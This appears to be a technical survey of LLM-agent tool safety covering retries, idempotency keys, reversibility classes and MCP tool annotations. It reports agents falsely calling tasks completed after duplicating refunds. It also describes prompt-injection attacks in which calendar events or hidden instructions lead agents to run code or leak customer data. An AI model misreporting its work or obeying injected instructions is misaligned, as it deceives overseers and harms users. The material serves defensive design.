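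All 123 agents that waited at least a minute before resending a slow request still caused a duplicate. Nearly all of them were using services whose status data lags, and they started counting the documented lag when they received the error, before the original request had run. Leading models repeated an effect less often when they had no way to check a request's status (13% of cases) than when they did (about 30%), because they usually asked the simulated human operator when they couldn't check.

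*AGIBenchmark* (2026) suggests that some agents check much less often. Its agents received an ambiguous reply in 310 episodes and called a status tool before any retry in only 60. The count is rough because it ignores whether the agent looked up the right object, and some agents may have stopped without checking or retrying.

The agent's final report is unlikely to reveal a duplicated effect. In LIMBO's main experiment, the agent reported the task as completed in 90% of episodes with a duplicate.

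### Idempotence and idempotency keys

An operation is idempotent if repeating it with the same arguments has no further effect. `set_delivery_address` is idempotent, because setting the same address twice has the same effect on the order as setting it once. `issue_refund` and `send_email` are not. MCP lets a server label a tool as idempotent, though only as a hint.

Developers can make some tools idempotent by having the arguments specify a final value instead of a change. In slides for the MCP Dev Summit, Munjal recommends this approach, so that a tool sets a quantity to 7 instead of adding 1. The shop could replace `issue_refund` with a tool that sets the total refunded on an order to 3900 cents, so repeating the call would not refund any more money.

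Idempotence does not protect against a delayed request that runs after a newer one. *Checking Retry Transparency in Agent Tools* (2026) therefore tests whether an older attempt can undo the result after the tool has confirmed success. Suppose a `set_delivery_address` call times out, its retry succeeds, and the customer later switches to a neighbour's address. If the delayed original then runs, the parcel goes to the wrong house. The server can prevent this by numbering each version of the order and rejecting changes based on an old one.

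If a tool is not naturally idempotent, the server can accept an idempotency key with each mutating call and store the key with the result. If another call arrives with the same key, the server returns the stored result and does nothing else. In the lamp example, the retry would return the original confirmation and the customer would have 39 euros.

The server must save the key and the refund in a single database transaction. If it saved the refund first and crashed before saving the key, a retry would pay the refund again. Keys also expire. Liu and colleagues assume a service that keeps them for 24 hours, after which the same key no longer makes a retry safe.

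Li measured the effect of keys by adding them to every tool in LIMBO that could otherwise repeat an effect. The overall duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4% without changing the models. Agents supplied a key in 98% of the episodes with faults. None of the 432 retries that resent a slow request with its original key caused a duplicate, compared with 68% of the 56 retries where the original call had no key. In two other cases the agent invented a new key, for instance by adding `-retry1` to the old one, and both caused duplicates.

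Waiting before checking is a weaker remedy. When requests never took longer than 90 seconds, a harness that waited two minutes before checking produced exactly one effect in 99% of episodes. With delays of up to two hours, a harness that waited an hour did so in only 84% of episodes, and an episode took 50 minutes on average. When the harness attached keys instead, 94% of episodes had exactly one effect, and an episode took a minute and a half.

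### One key for each intended effect

Developers often compute a key from the request, so that identical requests get the same key. In *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026), the key is a hash (a short code) of the agent's identity, the type of action, the arguments and the current time interval.

This works for ordinary software, which resends the saved request unchanged. A language model usually writes the call again. tianpan.co's *Exactly-Once Was Hard Before Your Agent Could Retry Itself* (2026), a blog post, points out that the model may reword an argument, round a number differently or add a field. Two attempts at the lamp refund might contain these notes:

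```
Original:  "note": "Lamp arrived broken"
Retry:     "note": "Customer reports that the lamp arrived broken"
```

The hashes differ, so the server treats the retry as a new refund and pays twice. Putting the fields into a fixed order before hashing would not help, because the wording has changed. The time interval can also cause a duplicate refund. If a new interval starts every five minutes, a call at 11:59 and an identical retry at 12:01 get different keys.

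Hashing the arguments can also block a legitimate refund. If a customer bought two identical lamps and both arrived broken, the two refunds of 3900 cents may have the same arguments. The server would then return the stored result of the first refund for the second request and send no money.

The idempotency key should identify the intended effect, such as the refund for a particular lamp. Munjal recommends creating the key before the first attempt. Li suggests that the harness keep one key per intended effect and use it in place of any key the model supplies on a retry.

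RetryBench provides another reason to let the harness manage keys. Liu and colleagues showed GPT-5.6 Luna the valid key for a timed-out request together with an invalid one. When the prompt called the invalid key an "alternative key string", Luna retried with the valid key in 39 of 40 decisions. When the prompt called it a "candidate recovery key", Luna retried with the valid key in only 10 of 40, retried with the invalid key in 11, and left the problem unresolved in 19. GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra always chose correctly, so stronger models may avoid this mistake, but keeping keys out of the context prevents it for any model.

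The harness still has to recognise when a new call is a retry. It can resend the saved call itself before the model writes another. If the model writes a new call, the harness can compare the fields that identify the effect and ignore the note. For refunds, these fields would be the order and the item, so the tool schema needs an item field to distinguish the two lamps. While the outcome of a refund is unknown, the harness should treat any further refund call for that item as a retry.

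The harness should then send the saved arguments along with the saved key. LIMBO's billing service, which Li modelled on the payment company Stripe, rejects a known key if the arguments differ, so even a reworded note could cause an error. The harness also needs to keep its keys outside the agent's saved state. Otherwise, restoring an earlier checkpoint can repeat old calls under new keys.

### When to retry

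The right response depends on the error and on whether the call mutates:

| Outcome | Call that only reads | Mutating call |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid input, rejected before execution | Correct the arguments and send the call again | Do the same, but ask the customer if the correction requires a guess |
| Permission refused | Stop and report the refusal | Stop and report it, without trying another tool |
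| Temporary fault, with certainty that nothing ran | Wait and retry a limited number of times | Do the same, keeping the key |
| Unknown outcome | Retry a limited number of times | Resend the saved call with its key; without a key, follow the steps below |

Without an idempotency key, the harness should wait until the original request can no longer run, then check whether the refund went through. If the service documents no such time limit, or there is no reliable way to check, a person should decide whether to retry. The harness should also tell the customer that it is uncertain whether the refund went through.

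According to Liu and colleagues, a retry is safe only if a valid key protects it or the evidence proves that the original call had no effect and never will. A retry without either is unjustified even if it happens to cause no duplicate. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) extends this reasoning to every possible response, including attempts to reverse an effect. The method rejects any action that would cause a new problem in some possible state, however unlikely. If the shop tries to take back a duplicated refund and that call times out, it has another unknown outcome to resolve.

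Most general server errors belong in the "unknown" row. In LIMBO, a service sometimes carried out a request and then returned HTTP 500, the standard code for an internal server error. Leading models repeated the effect in 8% of these episodes, compared with 0.5% after a timeout with the same cause.

Automatic retries in client software can cause many more duplicated effects. When Li added a common default that resends calls up to three times after timeouts, server errors and rate limits, the share of episodes with exactly one of each intended effect fell from 72% to 50%, because the software had repeated the call before the model saw any error. Retrying only after rate limits and "service unavailable" errors left the share almost unchanged.

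Instructions in the prompt reduce duplicated effects but do not eliminate them. When Li removed the sentence asking for every action to happen exactly once, duplicates rose from 12% to 22% on faults that a check could resolve. They rose from 58% to 71% on requests still in progress, so most of these requests led to duplicates even with the instruction.

A harness that overstates its protection against duplicates can also make them more common. Li's harness told GPT-6 Sol that the harness would check before repeating any identical call. With this assurance, the model asked a person in 3% of episodes with slow requests, down from 12%. Duplicates rose from 50% to 71% because the check could not detect a request in progress.

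### When only part of a batch fails

When a model writes several calls in one response, the harness may run them at the same time. For the broken lamp, the agent might refund the price, change the delivery address for the rest of the order and email the customer to confirm both. If the address change and the email succeed but the refund times out, the customer has been told about a refund that may not have gone through.

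The harness should return a separate result for each call. If it returns one error for the whole batch, the model may repeat all three calls and send a second email. With separate results, the harness can leave the new address unchanged and resend only the refund, with its key. Holding the email until the other calls succeed would be safer still. Independent calls that only read data can run in parallel without this risk.

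A single call can also fail halfway. In one of LIMBO's tests, a call to insert many database rows saved the first half and then timed out. The correct response is to look up which rows exist and send only the missing ones. Across four models, agents created duplicates in 25% of these cases, but in none when the call accepted a key that let the service resume where it had stopped.

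## What makes an action reversible

If an agent retries a payment and sends a customer 39 euros twice, it can't simply take the second payment back. A mistaken change to a delivery address is easier to reverse, as long as someone notices before the parcel leaves and still has the old address.

Researchers in automated planning, a branch of AI that computes sequences of actions for reaching a goal, have a precise definition for this. Chrpa, Faber and Morak (2021), in *Universal and Uniform Action Reversibility*, call an action reversible if some sequence of further actions restores the state before it:

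```
s = γ(γ(s, a), π)
```

Here `s` is the state before action `a`, `π` is the sequence of further actions, and `γ` gives the state that results from applying an action or a sequence. In the paper's example, a truck drives from A to B on a one-way road. The drive is reversible if other roads lead from B through C back to A, and irreversible if no route leads back.

A truck that has driven to a new location can return by the same route whatever packages it is carrying. Many tool calls have no such fixed undo. *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo, 2026) builds on earlier planning work to explain why. If an action overwrites a value that its precondition (the conditions for running it) does not specify, different starting states can become identical, and no single plan leads back to each of them. For example, `set_delivery_address` can redirect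 an order bound for Lisbon and one bound for Oslo to the same address in Madrid. The agent needs each order's old address to restore it, so it has to call `get_order` before the change.

The result of undoing an action can also be uncertain. *Weak and Strong Reversibility of Non-deterministic Actions* (Med, Chrpa and colleagues, 2024) calls an action weakly reversible if undoing it might work, and strongly reversible if undoing it always works eventually. Opening a window is only weakly reversible if the window may break when someone closes it.

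Canonaco and colleagues add a cost to each step. In their example, an agent shops online, and every action costs 1 except returning an item, which costs 10. To undo an order, the agent cancels or returns it, searches for the item again and puts it back in the cart. This costs at least 3 before shipping and 12 after. But the item may become unavailable each time the agent tries to put it back, so the cost has no upper limit. Their method found a guaranteed way back for 889 of 1,871 actions in planning benchmarks, but for 506 of these, the one it found had no cost limit. It could not classify another 813 actions.

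### Three conditions for exact restoration

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, turn the idea into three conditions that a developer can check for a tool call:

1. The prior state was recorded in full, in a version history that the actor can open or in a copy made before the call.
2. The actor can already write that state back without another person's help.
3. No outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

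Each condition can fail while the other two hold. For example, an agent might overwrite the address on an order and notice the mistake a minute later. It has permission to correct the order, and no outsider has seen the new address, but it can't restore the old address because nobody recorded it.

In another case, the agent uses `run_sql` to delete the staff's notes on an order. Last night's backup contains all of them and no outsider has noticed, but only the database administrator can restore a backup.

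The third condition fails if the agent sets the lamp's price on the website to 3.90 euros instead of 39. The agent knows the right price and can restore it, but a customer has already ordered ten lamps.

Under the second condition, whether an action is reversible depends on who is trying to reverse it. The administrator can restore the deleted notes but the agent cannot, so anyone who calls an action reversible should say who can reverse it. An audit log, which lists every change, may satisfy only the first of the three conditions.

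### Reversible, compensable and irreversible

An action is reversible if the party that took it can restore the prior state exactly. It is compensable if that party cannot restore the state but can offset the effect using a bounded amount of resources that it is willing to spend. If neither is possible, the action is irreversible.

The idea of compensation comes from database research. In the saga pattern, which Garcia-Molina and Salem described in 1987, each step of a long transaction has a second step that makes up for it if the transaction fails. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, apply this to agents whose users change their minds halfway through a task, and sort actions into four classes:

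| Class | Definition | Example from the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Idempotent | Does not change the world | `get_order` |
| Reversible | Another action undoes it exactly | `set_delivery_address`, before dispatch and with the old address on record |
| Compensable | Another action leads to an acceptable state | `send_email` with a wrong delivery date, followed by a correction |
| Irreversible | No compensation exists, or it costs too much | `issue_refund`, once the payment has settled |

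The name of the first class is confusing, because `set_delivery_address` is also idempotent in the usual sense.

Zhai and colleagues show that once an agent has taken a compensable action that conflicts with the user's new wishes, no algorithm can avoid having to compensate for it. If the action is irreversible, the agent cannot fully satisfy the new wishes at all. Even a better model can't unsend an email, but it can wait to send one until the customer has confirmed the details. Zhai and colleagues also recommend delaying irreversible steps.

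They summarise a set of tools with a reversibility ratio:

```
ρ = (idempotent tools + reversible tools) / all tools available for the task
```

If `run_sql` counts as irreversible because it can delete data, the shop's ratio is 2/5, or 0.4. Zhai and colleagues infer that in a run of `n` actions, at least `(1 − ρ) · n` will on average cause an unavoidable loss if the user's wishes change. For ten calls by the support agent, that would be at least six. But this assumes that the agent uses its tools about equally often. If it calls `get_order` nine times for every refund, only one call in ten causes such a loss. Adding five lookup tools would also raise the ratio to 0.7 without making any refund easier to recover. Counting calls in the agent's logs would give a better estimate.

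Zhai and colleagues class a sent email as compensable, while Waghmare and Sufi class any deliberate delivery of content to outsiders as irreversible, even if the sender can delete the stored message. The right classification depends on what was wrong with the email. A second email can correct a wrong delivery date, but it can't undo the disclosure of another customer's address. A harness usually can't predict which mistake the model will make, so the stricter rule is the better default.

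Waghmare and Sufi are less strict about incidental notifications. Suppose the shop's software emails the customer whenever an address changes. They would still class the change as reversible if the agent can restore the address, even though the customer has already received the email. Their third condition, applied literally, would make the change irreversible. They acknowledge that the boundary needs clearer guidance.

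### Destructive, idempotent, harmful and authorised actions

Destructive calls delete or overwrite something, but many of them are reversible. For example, deleting a draft reply is reversible if the agent can restore it from the version history. Sending an email isn't destructive, but the sender can't undo it.

An action is reversible if its effect can be undone. This differs from idempotence, which means that repeating a call has no further effect. Deleting all orders from 2019 is idempotent, because a second attempt finds nothing to delete, but it is irreversible without a backup. Adding one lamp to the stock count can be reversed by subtracting one, but it is not idempotent, because repeating the call makes the count wrong.

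A reversible or compensable action can also do harm before anyone corrects it. Suppose the agent refunds 390 euros instead of 39, and the shop claws back the difference a week later. By then the customer has paid rent from the account, and the clawback leaves it overdrawn. An unnecessary thank-you email is irreversible but does almost no harm. Waghmare and Sufi therefore advise against using reversibility in place of a judgement about severity.

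Whether an action is reversible is separate from whether it is permitted. A customer who requests a refund they are entitled to has authorised it, but the agent may be unable to reverse it. If the same customer asks the agent to change a stranger's delivery address, the agent can later change it back, but it had no right to alter that order.

Blocking every action that can't be undone also blocks work that people want done. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) tested a gate that looks for a way to undo each proposed change and refuses the call if it finds none good enough. In simulated retail conversations, the gate lowered the average task score of five of the six models. One possible reason is that retail customers often ask for things that are hard to undo, though the experiment does not establish this.

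### Hard cases

Suppose the agent gives order A-10482 the wrong address. Before dispatch, it can restore the previous address and the mistake has no consequences. After dispatch, the same correction may still update the database, but the parcel will already be on its way to the wrong house. The planning definition classifies the change correctly only if the "state" includes the parcel as well as the database record. If the carrier will redirect the parcel for a fee, the change is compensable.

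An agent cannot fully reverse a public post once someone has read it. If it answers a review on the shop's website and includes the customer's home address, deleting the reply restores the page, but everyone who read the reply still knows the address. A reply that nobody had read would meet the third condition, but the agent can rarely confirm that nobody has seen it, because a search engine or an email alert may already have copied the text. It is safer to treat publishing as irreversible from the start.

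Reading can disclose data too. When the agent looks up a customer's address on an outside map service, it changes nothing in the shop's database, but it sends the address to the service, which may keep it in its logs. An attacker can exploit this by hiding an instruction for the agent to fetch a web page whose link contains the customer's details. Waghmare and Sufi's software therefore treats a call that can send data out as irreversible once the agent has read data in the same session, unless every destination is on an approved list.

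Restoring the exact prior state can do damage when other people are working on the same data. Suppose the agent changes the address on an order, and an hour later a colleague adds the customer's phone number. If the agent restores its saved copy of the whole order, the phone number disappears. Under the planning definition, this is a perfect undo, since the order is exactly as it was before the agent acted. Waghmare and Sufi produced the same loss with files and databases, and they treat preserving later work as a separate requirement. The agent should restore only the address, and only if nobody has corrected it since.

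Some actions can be undone only for a limited time. If the payment company lets the shop cancel a refund until midnight, the refund is reversible until then and at best compensable afterwards. How useful this recovery window is depends on how quickly the shop notices a mistake. A 12-hour window helps little if the shop only discovers wrong refunds when it checks its accounts at the end of the month.

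If every step in a sequence is reversible under the planning definition, the whole sequence is too, because the agent can undo the steps in reverse order. In practice, steps that each look reversible can add up to an irreversible result when developers leave something out of the state. Suppose the shop's software keeps the ten previous versions of each product description, and the agent edits one description eleven times. Each edit looks reversible, but the eleventh removes the original text from the history. Recovery windows can also close during a long task, and many small undos can together take more time or money than the shop would accept.

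Kang and colleagues' gate gives each undo step a score from 0 to 1 and scores a sequence by its weakest step, so it catches a single irreversible step among many reversible ones. It would not catch the eleven edits if each scored 1, or account for the fact that a thousand small compensations take more work than one.

### Graded reversibility in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error, researchers have mostly treated reversibility as a matter of degree. Google's *Self-Supervised Reversibility-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (2021) suggests estimating how easily an agent can reverse an action rather than whether it can.

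*Leave no Trace* (Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues, 2017) trained simulated robots to do a task and also to return to the starting position. Before each action, the program consulted the part that had learned to return, which in the simplest version estimated the probability of getting back afterwards. If the estimate was too low, the program cancelled the action and sent the robot back to the start. In a small grid world, raising the required value from 0 to 0.4 reduced resets from outside by 78%, without increasing the number of steps needed to learn the task.

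Like the robots, a harness can check whether a call can be undone before running it. The robots' training is hard to copy, though, because they learned partly from failed attempts to return. A shop can't let an agent practise on real refunds, and in a simulation the agent learns only the ways of undoing an action that the developers thought to include.

The size of a loss matters as well. Under a simple test of whether the original state is still reachable, breaking one vase counts the same as breaking a hundred. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, instead measure how many states an agent has put out of reach:

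```
d(s; b) = average over all states x of max(R(b; x) − R(s; x), 0)
```

`R(s; x)` measures, from 0 to 1, how easily the agent can reach state `x` from the current state `s`, and `b` is a baseline state. Suppose an order has two staff notes that nobody can recreate. Each note either exists or is gone, so there are four states, all reachable at first. Deleting one note makes two of the four unreachable, so the penalty is 2/4, or 0.5. Deleting both makes three unreachable, so the penalty is 0.75. The simple test gives 1 in both cases.

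The choice of baseline mattered just as much. When Krakovna and colleagues used the starting state as the baseline, the agent took a dish of sushi off a conveyor belt to stop a person from eating it, because eating it would have been irreversible. When they used the state that would have resulted if the agent had never acted, an agent rewarded for rescuing a vase from a belt put it back afterwards, so it broke as it would have anyway. Comparing each action with doing nothing at that step avoided both problems.

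The lesson about baselines is the part of this work that applies best to tool calls. A support agent that tries to leave the database as it found it would erase a colleague's edits, much as the simulated agent removed the sushi. An agent that tries to make the final state look as if it had never acted might take back a refund the customer was owed. The formula is harder to use because it compares every pair of states, which Krakovna and colleagues note is feasible only in simple grid worlds.

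*There Is No Turning Back* (2021) estimates reversibility from records of past behaviour, without a model of the environment. A program learns to put pairs of events in chronological order. If two events always occur in the same order, an irreversible change probably separates them. In the shop's logs, for example, "packed" would always come before "delivered".

Such a method can also misread logs. If the agent always calls `get_order` before `issue_refund`, the sequence is fixed by habit, even though reading an order changes nothing. *Learning to Undo* (2025) criticises the method for applying one threshold to every action and for looking only at a fixed span of time, which misses undos that take longer. For example, a lamp returned after six weeks could easily fall outside that span.

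### A property of the tool, the call or the state?

Labelling each tool once is the simplest approach. The developer knows the label before the agent starts, and a harness can apply it without inspecting the arguments. This may be enough for tools with one narrow function, but not for `run_sql`, which can run a harmless lookup or delete every order. Labelling it by its worst case would class all of the agent's queries as irreversible.

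The harness can distinguish those two queries by their arguments, which it already has. Waghmare and Sufi classify each call by the tool's broadest effect and lower the class only if the call matches a narrow, explicitly defined form.

Two identical calls can differ in whether they are reversible. A `set_delivery_address` call with the same order number and address can be reversed in the morning but not after the van leaves at noon. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, reopening a closed browser tab sometimes restored the full draft and sometimes left an empty field, depending on the browser and how the page stored the text.

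Strictly, then, reversibility is a property of a call made in a particular state, as in the planning definition. This is difficult to apply in practice because the harness has to look up the state before each call, and the state may change before the call runs, for example if the van leaves. Reversibility can also be very hard to compute. *On Action Reversibility in Lifted Planning* (Morak, Chrpa and colleagues, 2026) proves that no algorithm can decide in general whether every possible call to a parameterised action, the planning equivalent of a tool, is reversible in the states that a given condition describes.

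Deciding whether an action is reversible is easier when one fixed undo has to work in every state. Morak and colleagues show that a parameterised action has such an undo exactly when at least one of its calls does, so a single label for the tool is correct. The action's precondition must specify everything that the action and its undo touch.

A developer can design a tool to meet this requirement. The shop could change `set_delivery_address` so that it takes both the current address and the new one, and have the server refuse the call if the current address doesn't match or the parcel has left. The undo is then always the same call with the two addresses swapped. It can't overwrite a colleague's later correction, because the current address would no longer match. The undo still stops working once the parcel has left, and no change to the tool can reverse the disclosure if an automatic email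 has already revealed an address to a customer.

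## Labelling tools by their side effects

A harness rarely has enough information about the state of the world to determine whether a particular call is reversible. MCP offers a rougher guide by letting servers attach labels, called tool annotations, to each tool. The need for such labels has grown because agents now do much more than look things up. In *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (2026), Stein analysed 177,436 published tools and found that tools that change external environments rose from 27% to 65% of tool use between November 2024 and February 2026.

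### Four hints and their defaults

The March 2025 revision of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) introduced four yes-or-no annotations about a tool's behaviour. The MCP schema reference defines them, and *Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary*, a March 2026 post on the MCP blog, gives an example of how a client might use each one.

| Hint | Meaning when `true` | Value if the server omits it | What a client might do when it is `true` |
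|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool does not modify its environment | `false` | Skip the confirmation dialog |
| `destructiveHint` | The tool may make destructive updates (`false` means that it only adds things) | `true` | Show a warning before the call |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating a call with the same arguments has no further effect | `false` | Retry after a failure |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool may deal with outside entities, as a web search does | `true` | Check the output for untrusted content |

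The destructive and idempotent hints count only if the tool is not read-only.

A client that follows the defaults assumes that an unlabelled tool may destroy data, have a further effect each time it runs and interact with external entities. Writing `destructiveHint: true` therefore gives such a client no new information. Only the opposite values, such as `readOnlyHint: true` or `destructiveHint: false`, add information, and each is a reason for the client to be less careful.

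### Labels for the shop's tools

Applied literally, the definitions give the shop's tools these labels:

| Tool | Read-only | Destructive | Idempotent | Open-world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `get_order` | `true` | – | – | `false` |
| `set_delivery_address` | `false` | `true` | `true` | `false` |
| `issue_refund` | `false` | `false` | `false` | `true` |
| `send_email` | `false` | `false` | `false` | `true` |
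| `run_sql` | `false` | `true` | `false` | `false` |

In the third column, the refund and email tools can both accurately be labelled `destructiveHint: false`. A refund adds a payment and an email adds a message, so both tools make "only additive updates", yet their effects are the hardest for the shop to reverse. *When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a broader definition, under which sending messages and moving money are both destructive. The shop can have these two tools treated as destructive by omitting the hint, so that the default applies.

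Developers also disagree about whether overwriting data counts as destructive. A tool that changes an address replaces the old one, which looks like a destructive update, but the documentation of a toolkit for the web framework Nuxt labels its example update tool non-destructive. Two servers could therefore offer the same address tool with opposite labels.

The label on `run_sql` must cover the worst query the tool accepts, so a harmless `SELECT` gets the same warning as a `DELETE`. The closed-world label on `get_order` can also mislead. The shop's database is closed, but an order may include a customer's remark, which could contain instructions aimed at the agent.

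None of the four hints specifies which call would undo an action, how much money or effort that would take, or how long it stays possible. For example, the labels on `set_delivery_address` are the same before and after the parcel leaves, even though an address change may no longer be reversible by then.

In *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) described eight ways in which a series of calls can leave the world in the wrong state, then asked what information a tool would have to provide for a harness to rule out each one. Three of the eight start from a call with an unknown outcome. After a refund times out, the harness can send it again and pay twice, assume it succeeded and leave the customer without the money, or reverse a payment that the customer never received. To avoid all three, the harness needs a reliable way to find out what happened, but there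 is no hint for whether a tool has one.

The hints cover only one of the eight requirements, and only partly. `idempotentHint` can mark a call as safe to repeat, but it doesn't provide an idempotency key. If the shop made a key a required argument of `issue_refund`, it could label the tool idempotent, because a repeat with the same arguments would include the same key. A client would still have to learn from the schema or description that a retry needs the original key. Trofimov and Novikov point out that clients have to learn any such arrangement separately for each tool.

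### Can a client trust the labels?

A dishonest server can label a tool read-only even if the tool deletes the user's files. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, raised this problem while reviewing the original proposal. Spahr-Summers thought the information would be very useful if it could be trusted, but asked what a client could do with a flag known to be unreliable. Basil Hosmer went further and argued that clients should ignore every annotation from an untrusted server, even a tool's display title.

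As a compromise, the protocol's developers called every annotation a hint and told clients to distrust hints by default, but allowed them to rely more on hints from servers they know well. The current Model Context Protocol specification still requires clients to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. Under the schema reference, clients should never base decisions about tool use on annotations from untrusted servers, which is closer to Hosmer's position.

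Hosmer's rule has little downside where the defaults apply. The only hints that would change a careful client's behaviour are ones that make it less cautious, and a dishonest server would fake those. If such a server gave a false warning, the user would only see one extra dialog.

The March 2026 post separates hints from contracts: "Hints inform decisions; contracts enforce them." A safeguard that works only when a label is true belongs in the authorisation layer, the transport or the runtime. For example, the shop can use a read-only label to decide whether to show an employee a dialog, but it should rely on the database account's permissions to stop `run_sql` from deleting orders.

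Trust is easy to establish for tools that the shop's own developers wrote, but harder for a server someone found on the internet. Most clients do not distinguish the two. According to the post, they treat a server as trusted once it is installed.

### How servers and clients use the hints

Many servers don't label their tools. In the random sample described in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, 72 servers annotated every tool, 122 annotated none, and no server annotated only some. Of all the tools in the sample, 58.8% had no annotations.

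In Trofimov and Novikov's much larger census of 98,291 tools from 4,838 remote servers in the official registry, 74.0% of the tools had at least one hint. But one publisher supplied 45% of the tools and set all four hints on every one. Without that publisher, the share falls to 52.8%.

Servers set `destructiveHint` on 65.8% of the tools in the census, but mostly alongside `readOnlyHint: true`, where it does not apply. Only 12.9% of tools had a `destructiveHint` that applied, and 3.1% were marked as destructive.

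Clients make even less use of the labels. Yao and colleagues read the source code of 41 open-source applications and software kits to trace their default behaviour. In 39 of them, a destructive hint made no difference to an ordinary call, because the program either asked the user for approval with or without the hint or never asked. One exception was Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, which uses the annotations to decide whether to ask. VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, ignores the destructive hint but doesn't ask for approval when a tool is marked read-only.

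Yao and colleagues then estimated what would happen if applications honoured the cautious defaults. They paired destructive tools from the registry with 25 of the applications. In 60.7% of the pairs, the call would run without enforced human approval. If every application asked for approval before calling any tool not labelled read-only or non-destructive, that share would fall to 5.4%.

The remaining 5.4% were tools that servers had labelled safe but the researchers judged destructive. This shows that labels can be wrong even if we assume no bad faith, though some of these cases may reflect the disagreement over definitions. The change would also produce many more questions. For tools that the researchers' software had flagged as risky but that turned out not to be destructive, the share of pairs in which the application asks would rise from 32.5% to 82.6%. Servers could reduce that share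 by labelling their harmless tools, but their developers have little reason to do so until clients honour the labels.

### Proposals for new hints

The Tool Annotations Interest Group, led by Sam Morrow of GitHub and Robert Reichel of OpenAI, is meant to consider developers' proposed additions together. Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter*, dated 20 April 2026, mentions six proposals and lists four for discussion, all drafts. The group can make recommendations but cannot change the specification.

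Tool Resolution is the draft most relevant to `run_sql`. Before making a call, a client would send the arguments to the server and ask which labels apply to that call. The server could then label a `SELECT` as read-only and a `DELETE` as destructive. The client would still depend on the server's honesty and its ability to recognise a harmless query.

Another draft, by Morrow and Reichel, would add labels for trust and sensitivity, including labels on the data that a tool returns. Once an agent had read sensitive data, the session would count as sensitive from then on. Developers have also suggested a `reversibleHint`, which would distinguish moving a file to the trash from deleting it permanently.

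None of these is close to adoption. In late November 2026, the Model Context Protocol's index of proposals listed no new behavioural hint as accepted or final. The protocol's roadmap of 16 November does not list them as priorities, so they face a longer wait and a higher bar for approval. The roadmap's entry on "primitive annotations" concerns a different feature, which marks the intended audience and importance of a piece of content.

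The Model Context Protocol blog explains that a proposal must be final and merged two and a half months before the March 2027 release to be included, which means by mid-January. It also needs a sponsor first, because under the protocol's *SEP guidelines* a proposal without one stays a draft and has not entered the formal process. September 2027 looks like the earliest realistic release, and developers should plan around the four existing hints until then.

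### Risk from combinations of tools

Even perfect labels on individual tools would miss dangers that come from combining them. Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for three capabilities that together allow data theft: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. A model cannot reliably tell its user's instructions from those an attacker has placed in a web page or an email, so the attacker can get an agent with all three capabilities to read private data and send it out.

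Researchers demonstrated such an attack by putting malicious instructions in the description of a Google Calendar event. The agent read the event through an MCP calendar server, then acted on the instructions with a tool that ran code on the user's computer. Reading a calendar is harmless in itself, but here it was combined with a tool that could run code. MCP makes these combinations easier to assemble because users often connect several servers in one session, and no server has information about what the others offer. The March 2026 post concludes that the risk is a property of the whole session.

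The shop's agent has all three capabilities from the first message. The customer's text is untrusted, `get_order` returns private data and `send_email` sends text out. Limiting `send_email` to the customer's own address does not help if the customer is the attacker and asks for someone else's order, so the server also has to restrict `get_order` to that customer's orders. The agent's chat reply can also send private data out, and no label covers it.

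A client could still use labels to track what has happened in a session. If every tool were labelled by whether it reads private data, returns untrusted content or can send data out, the client could require approval for any outgoing call once the session had both read private data and received untrusted content. `openWorldHint` is too coarse for this because it covers both receiving outside content and sending data to outsiders.

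### Five classes of reversibility

Waghmare and Sufi address several of these gaps with a registry of labels that is separate from the servers' own. They sort calls into five classes, R0 to R4, by what the agent could recover afterwards:

| Class | Recovery | Suggested policy | Example from the shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing outside has changed | Run the call | `get_order` |
| R1, restorable | The agent can restore the recorded prior state, and no outsider has observed the change | Run it, then notify | `set_delivery_address` before dispatch, with the old address saved |
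| R2, compensable | A known action leads to an acceptable state at a bounded cost | Ask, or use a pre-approved budget | The same call after dispatch, if the carrier redirects parcels for a fixed fee |
| R3, hard to recover | Recovery takes a person, an outside process or unbounded effort | Ask each time | `issue_refund`, if the shop must ask the customer for the money back |
| R4, irreversible | Nobody can recall the effect or compensate for it | Never run it autonomously | `send_email` |

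A person can still authorise an R4 call. The published software is simpler than the suggested policy because it prompts the user about R2, R3 and R4 calls and leaves calls in the two lowest classes to the client's existing rules.

A tool's base class reflects its broadest effect. For calls with particular arguments, such as a file edit in preview mode, the first matching rule in an ordered list can change the class. `run_sql` should stay in R4 unless the query matches a form that the shop has checked, because even a single `SELECT` can call a database function that changes data. A tool missing from the registry also goes into R4, unless it has annotations from a trusted server.

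An operator can lower a call's class to R1 by saving the prior state first. The record must state what the operator saves, how to restore it and how long the copy will last. If nothing confirms the copy before the call, the call keeps its original class. The software checks the record but does not make the backup, and it never lowers the class of a call that discloses information.

The registry covers 536 tools on 20 MCP servers, with 333 in R0, 31 in R1, 18 in R2, 39 in R3 and 115 in R4. More than half of the tools above R0 are labelled irreversible. All the labels are drafts that Waghmare and Sufi produced with AI assistance. The software passed all 738 checks of its rules, but the expected answers came from the same rules, so the checks show only that the code applies them correctly.

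### Registry labels compared with hints and a reviewer

Waghmare and Sufi also translated MCP hints into their classes. A read-only tool becomes R0. Among the rest, an open-world tool becomes R4, and a closed-world tool becomes R3 if it is destructive and R1 if it isn't. No combination gives R2, because MCP has no hint for compensation. The shop's `run_sql` would be classed as R3, although it can delete every order.

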